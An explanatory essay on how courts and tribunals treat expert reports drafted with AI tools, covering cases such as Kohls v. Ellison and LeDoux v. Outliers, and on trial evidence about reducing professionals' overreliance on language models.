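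Suppose that disclosing AI use lowers an expert's credibility by 5 points, and that being caught hiding it lowers it by 50. If she cares only about credibility, she does better by hiding it whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Better detection would encourage disclosure, but courts can also encourage it by not penalising harmless uses. Judge Flexman did this when he accepted the social worker's use of Copilot for transcription and grammar, although one judgment can't show whether other courts will do the same.

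Readers can be right to trust a report less after a declaration of AI use. If a model wrote the analysis from half a page of notes, a judge has good reason to ask the expert to explain it without consulting the report. The judge has no such reason if the model only corrected the expert's grammar. A declaration that says only "AI was used" invites the same suspicion in both cases, so experts whose use was harmless have the most to gain from describing it precisely.

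## Who answers for a report that a model got wrong?

An expert who signs a report answers for everything in it, including the parts a language model wrote, and an honest mistake may not excuse her. In the leading example, Kohls v. Ellison, a federal judge in Minnesota excluded the evidence of Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication at Stanford.

Minnesota restricts the use of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to injure a political candidate or influence an election. When two people challenged the law on free speech grounds, the state's attorney general submitted declarations from two experts on the dangers of deepfakes. One of the experts, Hancock, used GPT-4o to help draft his declaration, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's January 2025 order in *Kohls v. Ellison*. The declaration cited two academic articles that don't exist and gave the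 wrong authors for a third.

Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that Hancock's invented citations were an innocent mistake. He had explained in detail how it happened, and he stood by every claim in the declaration, including those with invented citations. She still excluded the declaration and refused to consider a corrected version, because he had signed the original under penalty of perjury and she no longer found him credible. She was also troubled that he normally checks the citations in his academic articles with reference software but hadn't done so for the court. She didn't object to his using AI for research.

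An expert who signs a report is therefore responsible for its citations as well as its opinion. This holds even if the opinion is right, because a judge who can't assess the science herself has to rely partly on the expert's care with things she can check. If he never opened the articles he cites, she has less reason to believe that he checked the rest.

### Whose opinion is it?

The Drug & Device Law Blog argues that the judge was right to exclude Hancock's declaration but gave the wrong reason. Even if every citation is genuine, an expert who repeats what a model wrote hasn't given his own opinion, and courts already stop experts from parroting other experts.

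The blog prefers the reasoning in a 2023 bankruptcy case, In re Celsius Network, in which the court excluded an expert's AI-generated report as unreliable. The AI produced the 172-page report within 72 hours, and the expert testified that people would have needed more than 1,000 hours to write it. He hadn't reviewed the sources it cited and didn't know whether his team had. The report also repeated whole paragraphs and contained other errors.

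In Matter of Weber, a 2024 New York case, an expert who had used Copilot couldn't remember his prompts, say which sources it had used or explain how it worked. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* and Mosby's *How not to use AI in expert evidence* report that he used it to check his damages calculations, though one blog describes it as the source of his figures. The judge tried the calculation in Copilot and got three different answers, none of which matched the expert's. The judge rejected the valuation partly for these reasons and partly because the expert hadn't accounted for fund fees or taxes.

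The judge also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. The reply was that experts should verify them first, and the judge concluded from this that Copilot's developers recognised the need for supervision by a trained person. The reply is weak evidence of what the developers thought, because Copilot generated it in the same way as its three different answers. Those answers are much better evidence that people should check its arithmetic before relying on it.

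In Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools (2025), another court allowed an expert to consult ChatGPT. The expert first wrote his report from decades of practical experience, then asked ChatGPT for the best way to secure a hammer head to its handle, and the answer matched his opinion. The judge accepted his testimony that he hadn't relied on ChatGPT, and the expert could defend his opinion without mentioning it.

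The Drug & Device Law Blog would exclude AI-generated reports unless someone can validate the underlying algorithms, which it considers impossible for most large language models. This rule makes sense when the model's output is the evidence, as with an unexplained damages figure. It is too strict for a statement that the expert can prove without the model, such as a date in a doctor's letter.

Experts can also rely uncritically on what a person tells them, rather than a model. In *David Abbott & Ors v Ministry of Defence* (2026), Christopher Lambie, a former Royal Marine whose military service damaged his hearing, claimed £370,003 for lost future earnings. Mr Justice Garnham found that Lambie's employment expert had adopted Lambie's account without testing it, and preferred the other side's expert. He awarded £64,800 for this part of the claim, before an agreed 10% reduction, mainly because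 Lambie's career had gone well despite his hearing loss.

The judge's reasons on this point don't mention AI, and neither does the Expert Witness Institute's case summary by Mosby (2026), *David Abbott & Ors v Ministry of Defence*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer claims that the court in Abbott also gave no weight to an AI tool's unexplained result, but Weber is the better documented example of that problem.

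### The lawyer, the employer, the client and the supplier

Rule 11 of the federal civil rules requires a lawyer who files an expert's report in a US federal court to make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and law behind the filing, and she can't delegate that duty to the expert. In Kohls, the attorney general's office said it hadn't known about the fake citations. Judge Provinzino believed this, but suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified its output.

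In *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence*, Brewster writes that courts have traditionally let lawyers rely on their experts without much checking. He thinks AI may have changed this, and that lawyers should at least confirm that every cited source exists and is accurate. He concedes that some clients can't afford the extra hours, and warns against having another AI tool do the checking. A lawyer can look up a cited article, but she probably can't tell whether a psychologist chose the right memory test.

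In Concord Music Group v. Anthropic (2025), a copyright case, Anthropic's side used the company's own model, Claude, to format citations in an expert's declaration, and Claude gave a real article a false title and false authors. The link was correct, and a person had found the article through Google, so the judge considered the error less grave than it first appeared. But the lead lawyer hadn't certified personally verifying the content, as the judge's standing order required. The judge struck out one paragraph of the declaration and had less confidence in the rest. Such errors can enter a report after the expert has finished writing, so the expert has to check the final version too.

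The lawyer played a much larger part in LeDoux v. Outliers, a case in Tacoma, Washington. The plaintiff, an Army nurse, blamed the defendants' supplements for a positive drug test. She alleged that the supplements contained amphetamines, and that the court-martial prosecution resulting from the test destroyed her career and led to the loss of her pension (Yeary, 2026).

In February 2026 the judge ordered the nurse's lawyer to explain why she shouldn't be sanctioned. Bloomberg Law's *Washington State Attorney Latest to Be Accused of AI Misuse* (2026) reports that the order concerned dozens of inaccurate citations in at least five filings. The lawyer "vehemently" denied the allegations at a hearing a week later, according to Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al* (2026). She eventually conceded that two AI tools had generated the false citations, that she hadn't understood how to use them,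 and that she had a role in preparing the expert reports. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* adds that the experts apparently hadn't verified the citations either.

*Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge imposed a $3,000 sanction on the nurse's lawyer. On 18 August the judge also excluded an expert whose report the nurse needed to get her case to trial. Without it the nurse had too little evidence, and the judge dismissed her claims for good. The nurse might have lost at trial anyway, but the false citations harmed her far more than they harmed her lawyer.

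A client in this position may be able to sue her lawyer for malpractice. Brewster says she would have to show that the lawyer breached a duty and that this harmed her, which seems hard if her case was already weak. He also suggests that lawyers write terms on AI into their contracts with experts, including damages if the expert breaks them. He thinks lawyers should probably at least tell clients when an expert relies heavily on AI.

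Most private clients can't do much with that information, because they hired an expert for knowledge they lack. An insurer or a council that commissions hundreds of reports can do more, because it sets the fee and the deadline and can ask for a sample of reports to compare with the files. If it pays for two hours' work on a 400-page file, it should know that nobody will read the whole file.

An employer can also prevent an expert from vouching for her own report. In Butler and National Disability Insurance Agency (2025), an Australian tribunal reviewed which supports the agency should fund for a disabled applicant. Madden (2025), in *NDIS*, quotes the tribunal's reasons. Two practitioners had written reports with the help of an AI program, apparently using only material the applicant had supplied, and had met the applicant only briefly by video or telephone.

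One of these reports justified the recommended supports partly by the applicant's "rural" location, although the applicant lived in an urban area. It also called the supports the "minimum necessary". The practitioner didn't recall using that phrase and said the program might have added it, or her supervisor might have without telling her.

The tribunal did not object to practitioners using AI to write up their own observations, but held that they must be responsible and accountable for the content. It found the reports of little help and upheld the agency's decision. It criticized the practitioner, even though the supervisor may have written the words. That seems right for her evidence, since she gave it as the author, but a supervisor who changes a report without telling its author should answer for the change too.

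None of these judges ordered the supplier of a tool to pay for an error. Even in Concord, where the supplier was a party to the case, the judge blamed the failure to check the citation. A good reason not to hold the supplier of a general-purpose model responsible for every bad report is that the supplier doesn't know what is in the file or what the court has asked. The case for responsibility is stronger when a company sells a tool for assessments and the tool silently drops the last 300 pages of a file. The expert can't check for a fault she has no way to see, and the supplier could easily add a warning.

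### Exclusion, lower weight, money and discipline

The outcomes in these cases have little to do with how serious the errors were.

| Case | Fault | Decision on the evidence | Result for the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohls v. Ellison | Two invented articles, wrong authors for a third | Whole declaration excluded | Minnesota still defeated the attempt to block its law |
| LeDoux v. Outliers | Several invented citations | Expert excluded | Claims dismissed |
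| Concord v. Anthropic | False title and authors for a real article | One paragraph struck out, less trust in the rest | Lower credibility counted in the judge's decision |
| Butler and NDIA | Statements and conclusions the authors couldn't explain | "Little assistance" | Agency's decision upheld |

Minnesota lost very little when the court excluded Hancock's declaration. The court still had the other expert's declaration, and it refused to block the law the same day. An appeals court upheld that refusal in February 2026, according to *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by the challengers' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The nurse in LeDoux had no other expert to rely on. A rule that excludes any expert who cites an invented source is simple and easy to enforce, but it will do the most harm to parties who can afford only one expert.

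A judge who gives a report less weight can still use the parts that are sound. The tribunal in Butler and the family court in the Cornwall case both did this. But nobody can tell how much weight the report lost. An expert who reads that a judge gave her evidence "little weight" doesn't learn whether the reason was the model, her notes or her answers in the witness box.

A court can order whoever caused the error to pay costs, which compensates the other side for its wasted time without excluding the client's evidence. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) describes a Utah case in which the defendants asked for costs and fees over what they called a "fraudulent report". The plaintiffs tried to replace their expert, and the court put the case on hold. The case ended on 30 September before the judge had ruled on any of these requests, so later courts have no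 decision to follow from it.

Professional discipline also spares the client, and could stop a careless expert from repeating the error. But Brewster finds that lawyers have so far faced little discipline over their experts' misuse of AI, and the accounts of the cases above don't mention any regulator acting against an expert. If the worst an expert faces is an embarrassing judgment and the loss of future work, a well-known professor has more to fear than someone who writes routine, unpublished reports.

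### What the court cases miss

Most of these disputes began with a false citation, and false citations are unusually easy to prove. In Kohls, a Google Scholar search found no article matching one of Hancock's citations, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *AI Use Casts Doubts on the Quality and Veracity*. Such a search takes a minute and needs no training in the expert's field, and the judge can repeat it.

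The other side needs its own expert to prove that a psychologist should have asked a restless girl about trauma, and that expert may have to assess the girl again. To prove that a summary left out a school report, someone has to read the file and realise that the report matters. Even then, the psychologist can say that she read the report and thought it unimportant.

Some errors are caught more often than others, which can distort the record of how common each kind is. Suppose that out of 1,000 reports, 20 contain an invented citation and 100 leave out an important fact. If opposing lawyers find half of the invented citations but only 2% of the omissions, ten invented citations and two omissions come to light. Invented citations then look five times as common as omissions, when they are actually a fifth as common.

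Other kinds of selection make the record even less representative. Some cases end before a judge rules, as the Utah case did. When a bank accepts a valuation or a school acts on a psychologist's report, there may never be an opponent who looks for errors. Lawyers who write about these decisions may also favour the ironic ones, such as one in which an expert on misinformation cited articles that don't exist. The case reports therefore don't show that invented citations are the main danger or that omissions are rare.

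If courts mostly punish false citations, a psychologist with one spare hour before a deadline has good reason to spend it checking her reference list rather than the school records. The Expert Witness Institute advises experts not to assume that they will spot a model's errors by eye just because they are working in their own field, and to be cautious about citing articles they haven't read. This is good advice, but an expert can follow it and still sign a report that omits a vital fact.

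If models invent fewer citations, judges may see fewer of these cases even if reports don't get much better. In the Stanford pilot of hospital summaries, hallucinations were rare, but omissions were still common.

### Is personal responsibility enough?

Making the expert alone responsible has advantages. She has met the person and has the file, so she is usually best placed to catch an error. If she, her employer, the lawyer and the supplier all shared the duty to check, each might assume that somebody else had done it. The court also knows whom to question.

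Holding a self-employed expert responsible is usually also fair. She decides how many reports to take on and keeps the fee. If she uses a model to double her output and stops reading the files, she creates the risk and profits from it.

A council social worker often has much less choice. Suppose her manager assigns her ten assessments a week, and checking each draft against the recording and the file takes four hours. Checking alone would take 40 hours a week, not counting visits. She can refuse the work, do it unpaid in the evenings, or sign drafts she hasn't properly checked. If the council dismisses her for signing them, her replacement will face the same workload and choice.

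The threat of punishment is also a weak remedy for errors that experts don't notice. Even the specially trained physicians in Pakistan did worse when the advice contained planted errors. A social worker who fears for her job may check more names and dates, but that won't help her notice that the draft leaves out the empty fridge. The threat is also small if omissions are rarely discovered.

Much of the disagreement is about who controls the time for checking. An expert should remain responsible for what she signs, since a court can't rely on a report that nobody takes responsibility for. But an employer that sets her workload should have to show that the workload left enough time for checking, for example by telling the court how many assessments it assigned that month. The court could also use those figures to tell when an expert is blaming her workload for ordinary carelessness.

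Experts can already state such limits in their reports. The Expert Witness Institute's *An expert report that is almost worse than useless* advises them to say if time or cost constraints affected a report, and how. In the memory case, the psychologist could write: "I had six hours for a 400-page file. I read the medical records in full but only a summary of the school records." The court would then know where an omission is most likely, and could ask who set the limit. An employee may be afraid to disclose a limit her own manager set, so it would help if judges routinely asked.

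### The person the report is about

People can lose a benefit, their liberty or custody of a child because of an assessment, and they usually have less money and expert help than the body that commissioned it.

The effect of a faulty report depends on which side it came from. If a council's report is unreliable, excluding it may help the parent. In Butler, the unreliable reports supported the disabled applicant, who was left trying to justify the use of AI in closing submissions. A person who depends on a report from her own side can be harmed twice by a model's error, because the report describes her wrongly and the tribunal then stops trusting it.

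People know facts about their own lives that the expert and the model may not. The applicant in Butler could have said at once that the address wasn't rural. A mother can see that the notes say "I'm now coping" when she said the opposite. The recording can settle the matter, but if the council has deleted it, she has only her memory to set against a professional's typed record, and a court may suspect her of changing her story.

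Specific questions are likely to achieve more than a general complaint that the expert used AI. In the Cornwall case, the social worker first disclosed her use of Copilot when answering questions about her report. A parent or her lawyer could ask who conducted each interview, which documents the expert read in full, which parts a model wrote, and what the expert did to rule out other explanations. An expert who has done the work can answer these quickly, so vague answers would give the court a reason to look further.

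Missing questions are much harder for the person assessed to spot. The restless girl's parents don't know that a psychologist should have asked about trauma, and the man in the memory case may not realise that his painkillers matter. He may also struggle to remember what he told the expert, since she was assessing him for memory problems. A second expert could find the gap, but would cost money and could repeat the omission by starting from the same summary.

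Even a successful challenge can leave the person assessed worse off for a time. A family court has to decide who will look after the child, and if the judge excludes the only assessment, she has less information about whether the child would be safe at home. A new assessment may take months, during which the child stays in temporary care or a detained person stays locked up. The court can limit the harm by ordering a quick reassessment of the disputed part instead of a full new one. If careless use of a model caused the error, the expert or her employer should pay for the reassessment, since the person assessed neither chose the tool nor could check its output.

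## Which ways of working reduce overreliance, and what do they cost?

Professional bodies and researchers recommend many safeguards against overreliance, but trials have tested only a few. The table lists the main safeguards, roughly in the order an expert would use them.

| Measure | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write down hypotheses and a test plan first | Professional judgement | Perhaps 15 minutes |
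| Form an opinion before seeing the model's | Randomised trial, no overall benefit | Slightly worse decisions when the model is good |
| Require source-linked output | Professional judgement | Time to open the links |
| Search the file for contrary facts | Experiments on human judgement, none with case files | An hour or two |
| Have the model criticise a finished draft | Before-and-after scores within a trial, clear gains | The expert writes the draft herself |
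| Keep a log | Professional judgement | A few minutes a day |
| Test the tool, set error limits and audit | Professional judgement | Staff time |

The trials tested physicians on short written cases, so they are indirect evidence about signed reports. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* found that traffic-light warnings helped physicians guard against wrong advice, but few experts could set up such a system themselves.

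### A written plan

In the memory case, the psychologist would start by writing down the explanations she can think of (brain injury, depression, a childhood difficulty, exaggeration) and the test or question that bears on each. She would then describe the case to a model and ask for possible explanations, leaving her own list out of the prompt so that it doesn't influence the answer. If the model suggested painkillers, which she hadn't listed, she would add a question about the dose.

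No trial seems to have tested written plans with assessors. Hudon cites a review of bias in forensic psychiatry that found structured methods more promising than being aware of one's biases. A written plan is a structured method, so the review supports it, but only weakly.

Keeping the model out of planning would probably be a mistake. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 physicians wrote treatment plans for difficult cases. The researchers scored each plan from 0 to 100 against an expert panel's list of what a good plan for that case should cover. Physicians averaged 53.4 unaided, 61.1 with reference material and 66.3 with a system that suggested alternative plans and the conditions for each. The gain was largest for naming the possible treatments and when to switch between them, which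 is close to what a psychologist does when she lists explanations.

The system drew on the same knowledge base as the reference material, so more than half of the 12.9-point gain may have come from access to good information rather than from the model's suggestions. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, a medical technology company, and the scores measure the content of the plans, not patient outcomes. Still, an expert who writes her own plan and then asks for additions can get much of this benefit without replacing her list with the model's.

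### Deciding before the model answers

Psychologists studied how people use advice long before they studied AI. Ibrahim and colleagues describe experiments in which a "judge" receives another person's advice and decides how to use it. Experimenters measured the advice's influence by comparing the judge's final answer with one given before the advice. Asking people to decide first was therefore partly a way to measure reliance, and designers later adopted it to reduce reliance.

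Later work treated the order of human and AI assessment as a design choice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) examined it in clinical imaging. Most earlier studies in that field had reported that AI tools made readers more accurate, but some had found that wrong advice made them less accurate, and in others the readers took longer without becoming more accurate, or ignored the tool. Radiology studies also found that readers anchored on AI findings they saw before making their own assessment, which suggested having them make that assessment first.

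Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested that remedy with a language model. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise every diagnosis.

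In one group, 27 physicians could read the model's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google or medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chat, read the model's response, and kept or revised their answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' first answers, without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then model | 82% |
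| Model first, then physician | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both groups' answers with the model scored higher than the unaided answers. The three-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) than those told to answer first. They also took about a minute less per case. That gap widened to a minute and a half after excluding six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, all of them in the group told to answer first.

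Deciding first therefore had no overall benefit in this trial, and it seems to have worsened performance on the decisions that matter most to a patient. However, the researchers planted no errors and the model was very good at these cases, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores.

An invented example shows how the result could reverse. Suppose that when the model is right, physicians who see its answer first are right 95% of the time, and those who decide first are right 90% of the time. When the model is wrong, those figures fall to 30% and 50%. If the model is right in 90% of cases, physicians who see its answer first are right more often overall, at 88.5% against 86%. If it is right in only 70% of cases, those who decide first do better, at 78% against 75.5%. The two groups do equally well when the model is right in 80% of cases. An expert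 rarely knows how accurate a model is on her kind of case, which is a reason to decide first when the model's answer would be hard to check.

Other studies don't settle the matter. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also compared diagnosing first with using the model throughout, but the first group were junior specialists and the second were residents, so differences in training could explain differences in the results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of overreliance when physicians saw suggestions while still questioning the patient.

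A trial in real clinics found no sign of anchoring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared the notes of specialists who had help from a pre-consultation chatbot with the notes of those who didn't. An attempt to sort the notes into the two groups did little better than chance, and the notes showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is reassuring, but the analysis looks for consistent differences, so it might have missed cases where the chatbot misled different doctors in different ways.

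Experts who decide before seeing a model's answer can still rely on it too much. The pathologists described earlier recorded their own estimates two weeks before they saw the software's figures, and some then changed a right answer to a wrong one. They may have forgotten their first answers by then, but a psychologist can keep hers in view while she reads the model's.

In the memory case, a provisional opinion could be a single page giving the most likely explanation, how sure she is, and what would change her mind. It might take half an hour. Even if writing it doesn't make her more accurate, she can later compare it with the final report to see what the model changed, which nobody can work out from the report alone.

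### Checking statements against their sources

Hudon recommends that chronologies and summaries point to the exact records behind them. Roca and colleagues built a tool for psychologists that retrieves passages from guidelines and case notes before the model answers, then shows the references. They cite evidence that retrieval can reduce hallucinations in health chatbots. But no trial seems to have shown that experts catch more errors when a draft has links, and a link only helps if the expert opens it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording how often users click on sources, since heavy use with few clicks may be a sign of overreliance.

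The format of the model's explanation can matter too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (2026) describes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A psychologist could therefore ask the model to set out the steps from the records to its conclusion, with a source for each. The steps may not be how the model reached the conclusion, but she can check each one against the file.

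Checking can use up the time that a draft saves. Suppose a draft saves the psychologist 180 minutes of writing and contains 200 statements. Without links, checking them all would take ten hours at the three minutes per statement assumed earlier. If the links cut the time per statement to one minute, checking takes 200 minutes, which is still 20 more than the draft saved. To break even, she would have to check each statement in 54 seconds.

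She could check a random sample instead. If four of the 200 statements are wrong and she checks 50, the chance that she finds none of the four is about 31%:

(150 × 149 × 148 × 147) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) = 0.31

The table compares several ways of checking this draft, on the assumption that she recognises every wrong statement she checks. The experiments with wrong advice suggest that this assumption is too optimistic.

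| What she checks | Minutes saved | Chance of finding no errors | Errors left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 180 | 100% | 4 |
| 50 at random | 130 | 31% | 3 |
| 100 at random | 80 | 6% | 2 |
| 50 at random, then the rest if any is wrong | 27, on average | 31% | 1.25 |
| All 200 | −20 | 0% | 0 |

Finding no errors in a sample of 50 is weak evidence that the draft is sound. The rule in the fourth row makes better use of the same sample, because she checks everything if she finds a single error. But she will find an error in more than two-thirds of such drafts, so the rule also removes most of the average time saving.

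A random check is as likely to cover a misspelt street name as the date of the first memory complaint. If 40 of the 200 statements bear on causation, she could check all 40 and add ten at random from the rest. This takes the same 50 minutes and covers every date that bears on the conclusion. However, she has to decide correctly which statements matter, and she may miss the importance of a fact that is presented as minor in the draft.

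The comparison understates the time saved by the model's draft a little, because the psychologist would also make mistakes in a report she wrote herself and would need to check it. If she normally spends an hour on that, checking all 200 statements adds only 140 minutes, and the draft still saves her 40 minutes overall.

None of these checks finds omissions, because all 200 statements can be correct in a draft that leaves out the school report.

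### Searching for contrary facts

The psychologist can find omissions without reading the whole file by searching it for evidence against her draft. Her written plan lists the rival explanations, and for each one she can ask what the file would contain if that explanation were true. A long-standing difficulty would show up in school reports, and heavy drinking might appear in emergency records. She could also search for missed medication and inconsistent accounts from other people, which are among Hudon's examples of facts whose omission can change the meaning of a report.

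Five searches that each return ten pages would give her about 100 minutes of reading, compared with more than 13 hours for the whole file. She would search the original documents, because searching the model's summary can't turn up what the summary left out.

Older research on considering the opposite supports the idea, but nobody seems to have tested whether such searches help experts restore missing facts to a report. The searches will miss facts that fit none of the explanations on the expert's list, as well as pages the scanner couldn't read. Reading the whole file is safer when it is short enough.

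### The model as critic

An expert can also write the report herself and then have a model criticise it. Some physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial did something similar, answering first and then seeing the model's response. The researchers scored their final diagnosis and next steps before and after they saw it. Scores rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12, 11 of them by one point out of four. The number of perfect scores rose from 61 to 88.

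More than four cases improved for each one that got worse, which is good evidence that a critic can help. But no group of physicians reviewed their answers without the model, so some of the gain may have come from looking at the case again, or from physicians putting less effort into a first answer they knew they could revise.

The design of the conversation may matter more than who goes first. In the earlier trial by Goh's group, which used the same cases and scoring, ordinary access to a language model gave physicians no clear benefit. Everett and colleagues credit their structured comparison for the improvement. But their physicians were also more used to these tools. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

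A model is less useful as a critic if it repeats the author's view. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but the answers still influenced its analyses. The researchers compared 58 of these analyses with physicians' first answers to the same cases. The model's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the physician's answers, and in 3% when it hadn't. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

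*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) is about the same influence, which can help or harm. A psychologist who pastes in her draft and asks for comments may get comments that assume her diagnosis is correct. She could instead give the model only the file in one chat and ask what it supports, then open a second chat for comments on her draft. If the first chat raises an explanation missing from her draft, she can look into it. This separation makes sense given the results, but the trial didn't test it.

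The expert also has to check the model's criticism. In one case, the model wrote that a patient had a fever, and a physician objected that the case description didn't say so. The model immediately corrected the error, writing that the measured temperature, 99.6 °F, was too low to count as a fever. A psychologist who accepts all of a model's suggestions is overrelying on it, even if she wrote the whole draft herself.

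The main drawback is that the expert gives up the model's help with drafting. If she writes the report herself and then spends 40 minutes on the model's criticism, she will finish later than she would have without the model. The report may well be better, but she has little reason to work this way if she adopted the model to save time.

### Keeping a log

Hudon says a log should contain the product and version, the date, the task, the prompts or template, the documents used, the reviewer, what she accepted or rejected, and any remaining limitations. An entry for the memory case might read: "3 June. Asked for a chronology of the medical records. Moved one entry from June to December after reading the doctor's letter."

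Running the prompt again later is a poor substitute for saving the output. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model sometimes suggested different diagnoses to different physicians for the same case. Without a saved copy, a psychologist may be unable to show what output she saw.

No trial has shown that logs make reports more accurate. They may help someone trace an error after it is found, and a supervisor can use them to spot risky habits. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much a user changes a model's draft. Few changes might mean that nobody checked the draft, or that it was good, so a supervisor would need to know what the expert compared the draft with. Writing the log takes a few minutes a day. A more serious drawback for some experts is that the other side may demand to see the log.

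### What organisations can do

A self-employed psychologist can't easily find out how often a tool omits a vital fact, because she uses it on a few cases and never learns what she missed, but a hospital or council can test it on old cases. Hudon recommends measuring omissions, hallucinations, bias and time saved on past or mock files, and setting limits on failure before anyone uses the tool for a real report. The test files should include witnesses who disagree, poor records, intoxication, suspected faking, cultural complications and legally sensitive wording, because almost any tool would look safe on easy files.

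Past cases are convenient for testing a model's summaries because an expert has already read the file. Testers can list the facts her report relied on and count how many appear in the summary. They also need someone to look for facts she missed, or they will count her omissions as correct.

Suppose the organisation tests 30 files and finds no serious omission. A tool that makes a serious omission in 10% of files would have only about a 4% chance of passing this test (0.9³⁰), so a failure rate that high is unlikely. A tool that does so in 2% of files would have a 55% chance of passing. A small test can therefore detect a tool that often makes serious omissions, but passing it doesn't show that they are rare.

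Testing also lets an organisation improve how it uses the tool. Hudon cites a study in which changes to the workflow substantially reduced errors in model-written notes. Testers should keep some files back for the final test, because a prompt they have adjusted until it works on one set of files may do worse on others.

Hudon also recommends a written limit on which tasks a model may do, a secure platform, staff training, and quarterly audits of errors, complaints and near misses. He acknowledges that some of his recommendations are inferences rather than results from trials in forensic psychiatry. Training is no guarantee against overreliance, since every physician in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of it.

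Surveyors already have binding rules of this kind. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) published a professional standard in September 2025 that has applied to all its members and regulated firms since 9 March 2026 (RICS, 2026). *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) covers any AI output with a "material impact" on the service. Its examples include a summary that a surveyor relies on when writing a report and a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate for a fault. The standard therefore covers the choice of evidence, which many rules on AI drafting omit.

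Before using such a system, a firm must consider the alternatives and the consequences of errors and bias, then record in writing why AI is the most appropriate tool for the task. It must keep a register of the systems it uses, their purposes and their next review dates. It must also keep a risk register, update it at least quarterly, and set out training at least once a year for staff who buy or use AI. According to RICS's *Key elements of the professional standard*, surveyors must also make a written decision about the reliability of each output that has a material impact. Where a system produces many outputs, they check random samples.

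The written decision may be the most useful part for the person who signs. A surveyor who has to explain why she trusts a list of places to inspect has a reason to ask what is missing from it, such as a cellar that a previous owner dug out without permission. But she could paste the same explanation into every file, and no trial has tested whether the standard reduces errors. RICS says it will take its standards into account in disciplinary cases, so skipping the decision could count against her.

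Checking random samples works better for an organisation than for a single report, provided that auditors read the whole file and don't just check the model's statements. Suppose a council produces 1,000 summaries a year, a tenth of them lack a relevant fact, and auditors compare a random 50 with the full files. They should find about five faulty summaries, and would almost certainly find at least one. Reading 50 files of 40 pages each, at two minutes a page, would take about 67 hours a year, and files of 400 pages would take ten times as long.

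An audit comes too late to help the people assessed in most of those reports, so experts still need time to check each draft before they sign. If a draft saves 180 minutes and the manager fills them with another case, the expert can check the draft only in her own time. If the manager sets aside 100 of those minutes for checking, the draft still saves 80, and the manager can use the audit to see whether 100 was enough.
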